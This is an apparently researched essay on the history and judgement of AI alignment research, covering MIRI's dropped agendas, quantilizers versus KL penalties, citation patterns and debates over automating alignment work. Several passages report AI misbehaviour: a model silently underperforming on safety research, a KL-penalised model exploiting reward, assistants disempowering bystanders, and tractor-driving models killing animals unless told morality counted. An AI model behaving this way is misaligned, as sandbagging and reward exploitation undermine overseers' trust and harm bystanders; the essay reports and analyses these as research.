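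Christiano compared his method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. Wei Dai replied that the history of cryptography had made him more pessimistic about alignment. In Christiano's experience, theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and systems fail because nobody acts on the warning. He was unsure whether examining actual cases would change his mind.

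Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, admired Christiano's post but pointed out that its main standards are judgement calls. Readers have to decide whether a story is plausible, whether an algorithm is precise enough to attack, and when to call it doomed.

### Judgement by peers

When arguments rest on judgement calls, it matters who is judging. Ruby Bloom, who also writes on LessWrong, distinguishes research that visibly succeeds from research that respected researchers agree is good. A medical researcher can check whether patients recover, but no one has yet aligned an AI system far more capable than people, so calling research good for that purpose amounts to predicting that it will help. Anyone can see the results of experiments on today's models, but how much those results will matter for much more capable systems is also a prediction.

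Bloom compares the process to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more. Suppose three researchers start with one vote each and pass it to whoever they think does the best work. Ana votes for Ben, Ben votes for Ana, and Cleo votes for Ana. In the next round, Ana has two votes, Ben has one and Cleo has none. Because the calculation counts only votes and not who is right, Cleo's opinion no longer has any weight, even if she has an objection that refutes Ben's work.

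Real communities are less mechanical than this. Bloom thinks the system may be the best available as long as people form their own opinions, but it gets worse as more of them defer to established researchers. Newcomers with unpopular theories of alignment are at a particular disadvantage because they have to persuade people one at a time, whereas an unknown inventor could silence doubts about heavier-than-air flight by building a machine that flew.

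One reader objected that agreement doesn't have to depend on reputation. If everyone multiplies 67 by 23 in their head, some will get it wrong, but they can compare their steps and settle on 1,541 without asking who is the best mathematician. Bloom accepted the example but doubted that it extends to alignment research. Some of the field's work can be checked in a similar way. Anyone can follow the recipe for an obfuscated argument step by step, and the counterexamples about the vault are nearly as easy to check. But the claim that impact measures won't help with powerful AI has no steps like these to compare.

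Funders have to act on claims that no experiment can settle. In 2019, Habryka recommended Turner for a grant despite doubting the research direction. This was a sensible way to hedge, because a careful researcher can change direction. Turner later came to share those doubts, but no experiment prompted the change, so it doesn't independently confirm the doubts and only adds another respected researcher's opinion.

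Turner came to favour *shard theory*, which he developed with Quintin Pope, over impact measures. According to the theory, rewards build up many separate influences on behaviour in a person or an AI system, rather than a single goal. Each of these influences, called shards, becomes active in situations like those that produced it. For example, a child who has enjoyed juice may develop a tendency to reach for juice when they see it, alongside a separate tendency to seek a parent's approval.

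Turner later wished that he and his collaborators had stated shard theory as separate propositions. These might be that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, that large networks end up with many context-dependent drives, and that developers can predict those drives from the training history. An experiment could then count against the third and leave the other two intact. When all the claims share one name, people are more likely to be for or against the whole theory, and their opinion of the people who proposed it can easily replace a judgment of any particular claim.

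### Alignment research by AI systems

AI systems may soon produce far more theory than people can read, which makes judging it more urgent. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is most optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments, formal methods or both. He calls the rest "conceptual alignment research".

For example, an AI system could write a hundred pages on whether a future vault system would contain a human simulator, and a reader would have to judge the argument just by thinking it through. If developers trained the system on readers' approval, they would reward arguments that sound right, which is the problem debate and amplification were meant to solve. Carlsmith proposes first automating a huge amount of checkable research, then using the results to make it safer to automate conceptual work. Better tests for deception, for instance,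 would give people more reason to trust an argument they can't fully assess. He thinks this plan has a real chance of working but could plausibly fail.

Steven Byrnes replied that the important distinction is how easily people can verify progress, and that treating conceptual research as a separate category is a distraction. He thinks some people in every field are good at recognising a correct idea from indirect hints. In the experimental sciences, they can keep collecting evidence until everyone else has to accept the idea. Because they can't do this in philosophy, bad ideas survive there, and the people who hold them gain senior positions and hire others who agree. If Byrnes is right, conceptual alignment research already had this problem before any AI system took part in it.

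John Wentworth has long argued that people who can't tell good work from bad can't solve the problem by delegating. He expects the main danger from early AI researchers to be plausible work that misses the hard part of the problem, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. If the hard part is conceptual, this is a serious objection to Carlsmith's plan, because success on checkable problems could make people more confident without bringing them closer to a solution. Christiano shares some of this concern. He warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop", and gives this as a reason for people to work on ambitious theory now. Meanwhile, ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible. Much of that work is designing estimators and comparing them with sampling, so people can measure whether an AI system's version is better.

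Anthropic made a similar choice in 2026 when it tested automated alignment researchers on problems that already had benchmarks. Such work can go wrong for reasons other than lack of ability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had silently underperformed on some safety research. People have a chance of noticing a low score on a benchmark, but there is no score for an argument about what a reporter would do in a vault that no one has built.

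## How are proposals dropped without being refuted, and do citations show it?

Researchers rarely publish their reasons for dropping a theory that no experiment can settle. Outsiders have to infer from indirect signs that the work has ended, and the signs are easy to misread.

### What an abandoned proposal leaves behind

Sometimes an author explains years later why they dropped a proposal. In 2022, Turner and Krakovna both wrote that they had stopped working on impact measures, even though one such measure, AUP, had succeeded in SafeLife two years earlier. More often a group just moves on, as Ought did when it turned to building Elicit.

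The person who asked *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* had even less evidence, only an impression from the teaching material of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and the small amount of new research. Nobody commented, perhaps because the answer seemed obvious or because the people who knew it never saw the question. A simple yes would have been misleading, because other methods still use decomposition. Many other proposals end without anyone asking whether people have given up on them.

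### An announced end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published one of the few formal notices. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, the basic mathematical theory of how an agent reasons and makes decisions. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new projects that involved more engineering, and kept most of the results private.

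MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the 2017 projects had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then the executive director, explained that the research he was most excited about had aimed to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks by making many small adjustments that each reduce the error. By "failed", Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main work. He gave three possible reasons for the failure but didn't know which was right: MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was inherently hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

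MIRI did not report finding a flaw in the theory, and only that would count as a refutation. Many of its staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, and a few kept trying to rescue the projects. Because most of the work was private, outsiders couldn't check the theory for flaws. In its notice, MIRI was unusually frank about the decision but gave other researchers almost nothing they could use to judge the idea.

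MIRI stopped mainly for lack of time. A year earlier it had described "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, and by the end of 2020 its leaders thought the work was moving too slowly to finish before someone built AGI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Lack of time can be a good reason to drop a correct theory, because a research programme that needs twenty years is of little use to someone who expects AGI in nine.

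MIRI's work on agent foundations continued after the 2020 notice, which praised two new theories in that area. In Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation. *Infra-Bayesianism*, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false.

MIRI stopped hosting that work in 2024. After the release of ChatGPT, its leaders had become more hopeful that governments might agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and they put policy and public communication ahead of research. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team. It praised the team's work, but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered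 keeping the team as a separate group with its own restricted funding. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that Demski had been out of a job for over a month.

In a note to the strategy update, a MIRI staff member named Lisa disagreed with the new priorities. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it develop theoretical frameworks to support regulation. The agent foundations team members planned to continue as independent researchers, so the people who knew the subject best had not dropped it, even though MIRI had.

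### Quantilizers and the penalty in today's training

An idea can also seem to have been dropped because a similar one is widely used under another name. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to a maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score. A maximizer will pick an action whose score is high only because of an error or omission in the scoring. For example, a maximizer told to make money on the stock market will ignore the possibility of causing a crash.

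A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, γ, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among these at random, in proportion to γ. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 trading plans, and the plan that looks most profitable would crash the market. The person picks that plan one time in 1,000, while an agent that maximises the score always picks it. With q = 10 percent, the quantilizer chooses among the top 100 plans, so it crashes the market one time in 100. With q = 1 percent, it does so one time in ten.

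MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of relying on γ. The bound holds because a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. Designers don't have to know which actions are dangerous, only that they are unlikely under γ.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If a disaster requires three unusual steps and a 10 percent quantilizer chooses each step separately, the disaster can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores. *When to use quantilization* adds that a quantilizer is the best choice only if some fairly common actions do much better than plain imitation, and that otherwise it is better to imitate people.

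Developers of language models often use a similar restraint. When they train a model on rewards, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is usually based on the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the trained model π and the starting model π<sub>0</sub> give to each answer y:

KL(π‖π<sub>0</sub>) = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log(π(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y)).

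If β is the weight of the penalty and R(y) is the reward, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π<sub>0</sub>(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows in a short derivation.

Both methods start from behaviour that people consider fairly safe and favour its higher-scoring parts. But a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores, while the penalised model also responds to their size. Suppose that, of the 1,000 plans, 900 earn a reward of 0, 99 earn 1, and the disastrous one earns more because of an error in the reward. With β = 1, the chance of disaster is:

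| Reward for the disastrous plan | 10% quantilizer | Model with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 95% |

A large enough error in the reward overwhelms the KL penalty but doesn't affect the quantilizer. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence would help only partly. The 10 percent quantilizer in this example has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from its starting distribution. Another model with the same divergence could choose the disastrous plan 43 percent of the time. This is possible because KL divergence is an average over answers and doesn't cap the increase in any single answer's probability.

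Some alignment researchers say the field ended up using quantilization by accident, when it added a KL penalty to keep models' outputs from becoming incoherent. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls quantilization a "closely related approach" to the KL penalty. It lists Taylor's paper and two later ones on quantilizers separately from the work that led to ChatGPT, and doesn't suggest that either line of work influenced the other. These citations therefore show that the two methods are similar, but not that one came from the other. The KL penalty also lacks Taylor's guarantee, the cap of 1/q.

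Cohen and colleagues also found a problem with using a starting model that only imitates trusted people. In a situation nobody has met before, an ideal imitator can't determine what those people would do, so it has to assign some probability to actions they would never take. It assigns more to simple patterns of behaviour, and "get as much reward as possible" is simple. Suppose it takes 20 extra bits of code to describe someone who behaves normally until some new event and then pursues reward by any means. The imitator assigns this possibility a probability of about one in a million (2<sup>−20</sup>). An agent that switches to the behaviour incurs a one-off penalty of about 14 (20 × log 2), however long it continues.

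The size of this penalty doesn't directly depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral, with a KL penalty and found that it did exploit simple behaviours to which the starting model had not given a very low probability. They called the result bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run one at full scale. Researchers were still proving theorems about questions close to Taylor's in 2024, in a paper that mentions quantilizers in one sentence.

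### What a citation can show

Citation counts alone may not show whether a line of research is alive because, as even a few citing passages show, a paper may use an earlier idea, extend it, contrast its own approach with it, or merely mention it. Whether citations to the founding papers on debate, amplification, relative reachability, AUP and the off-switch game are rising or falling remains open here, because neither yearly counts nor a bibliometric study of these papers was available.

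Overman and Bayati's method extends AUP by keeping its penalty and replacing the parts that were hard to compute. They also mention four proposals that they could have left out without changing their method. They mention debate and amplification as ways to supervise stronger systems, relative reachability as a predecessor of AUP, and the off-switch game in connection with letting people intervene.

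Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study AI assistants that help one person at a bystander's expense. In their simulated gridworlds, this happened in 27 to 96 percent of the environments, depending on the conditions. They drew on relative reachability's comparison with what would otherwise have happened, but argue that reachability is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a bystander can choose between two rooms, until an assistant moves obstacles so that the bystander ends up in each room half the time, whatever they do. Both rooms are still reachable, but the bystander has lost all control over the outcome. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much the bystander's actions influence what happens next, which captures this loss.

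*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models driving tractors in a simulated field would use a little extra fuel to avoid running over animals. It mentions relative reachability and AUP in a single sentence about earlier work on side effects.

| Citing paper | Earlier work | Type of citation |
|---|---|---|
| Overman and Bayati | AUP | Extension |
| Overman and Bayati | Debate, amplification, relative reachability, off-switch game | Mention |
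| Yang and colleagues | Relative reachability | Use and contrast |
| Yang and colleagues | AUP | Contrast |
| Brazilek and colleagues | Relative reachability, AUP | Mention |

Six of these nine citations are mere mentions. The sample is too small to estimate how common mentions are, and it isn't random. All three papers deal with side effects or oversight penalties, so it is unsurprising that they make little use of debate, which other researchers were developing in the same period.

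The sample does show how citations can increase after a research programme has ended. An introduction to side effects will usually mention AUP whether or not anyone still works on it. Suppose that 50 papers a year deal with side effects, 20 cite AUP and five try to improve it. If the field grows to 1,000 papers a year, 100 might cite AUP, five times as many as before, even though none try to improve it. Papers that criticise AUP, or cite it only as something they have replaced, also add to the total.

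Citations can also make a result sound stronger than it was. Yang and colleagues write that Turner and Tadepalli "demonstrate that reinforcement learning-based agents are power-seeking". Turner and Tadepalli's claim was narrower and came with an explicit caveat about real AI systems. A reader who knows the theorem only from later papers might think it settled a question that Turner and Tadepalli left open.

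An idea may also remain in use without adding to anyone's citation count. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure harm against what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, using the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. Armstrong and Levinstein had used much the same comparison in 2017. The resemblance doesn't show that the newer definition came from theirs, but theorists are clearly still interested in the question behind impact measures.

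### Was it right to leave theory behind?

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, thinks the field's turn towards practical work went badly wrong. In *What just happened?* (2026), he traces the main published arguments for that turn to Christiano, who thought AGI might come from scaling up existing methods, without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Ngo accepts that events have supported this view. But he thinks Christiano and MIRI both treated a theory of intelligence as useful mainly for building aligned AGI from scratch. Ngo is now enthusiastic about agent foundations because he thinks researchers could also use such a theory to align neural networks that others had built without it.

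Ngo also argues that the theories behind debate and amplification had little to do with the engineering their inventors went on to do. Christiano's case for the safety of amplification relied on models imitating people. But the inventors of these methods mostly worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, and they used it because it improved performance. This work led to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo thinks a far-sighted developer interested only in more capable AI would have done very little of this work differently.

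Another example is WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Some alignment researchers worked on it because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this, partly because of the InstructGPT ratings.

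Some researchers defended faster progress by saying that it would use up the easy improvements early and so prevent a more sudden jump later. Ngo objects that each of them assumed something else would still hold AI back. For example, one person speeds up algorithms and expects a shortage of chips to limit progress, while another invests in chips because they expect algorithms to improve slowly. If people find reasons to speed up every input, nothing is left to slow progress.

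The claim that theory and practice separated immediately is too strong. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters tested debate directly and uncovered obfuscated arguments, and its work on summarizing books tested decomposition. Ngo's case is more convincing about the work that made models useful to customers. But even if that work sped up AI, it doesn't follow that the neglected theories would have succeeded. Some of Ngo's readers think it was easier to make AI more capable than to align it, and that agent foundations has produced little. Others reply that only a few people have seriously tried. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. Ngo mainly objects that a community set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, did the opposite, and held nobody accountable.

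Other researchers think progress in language models has answered some of the questions that made theory seem urgent. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever learn human values, but Garriga-Alonso says models trained on human writing now understand those values "fairly innately". He also expects developers to have many chances to learn from their mistakes, because he thinks no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to take control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

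Garriga-Alonso and MIRI stopped doing similar kinds of work for opposite reasons. He thinks current methods will probably be enough for alignment, while MIRI's leaders think alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time. Someone who saw only that both had stopped could easily think they agreed.

Some researchers take positions in between. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that several earlier concerns don't apply to language models, but guesses that the field has done only 10 to 20 percent of the necessary work and is not on track to finish in time. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, said basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that much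 would start to fail once models were far beyond human ability. Debate and amplification were meant for such models, so success with today's models doesn't make the questions behind these proposals obsolete.

The tractor experiment also shows why a model's understanding of human values may not be enough. In one version, Brazilek and colleagues told the models that their score would depend partly on their morality, but didn't define it. Five of the six reasoning models then killed fewer than 6 percent of the animals, so they evidently knew what people would want. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six killed more than 84 percent.
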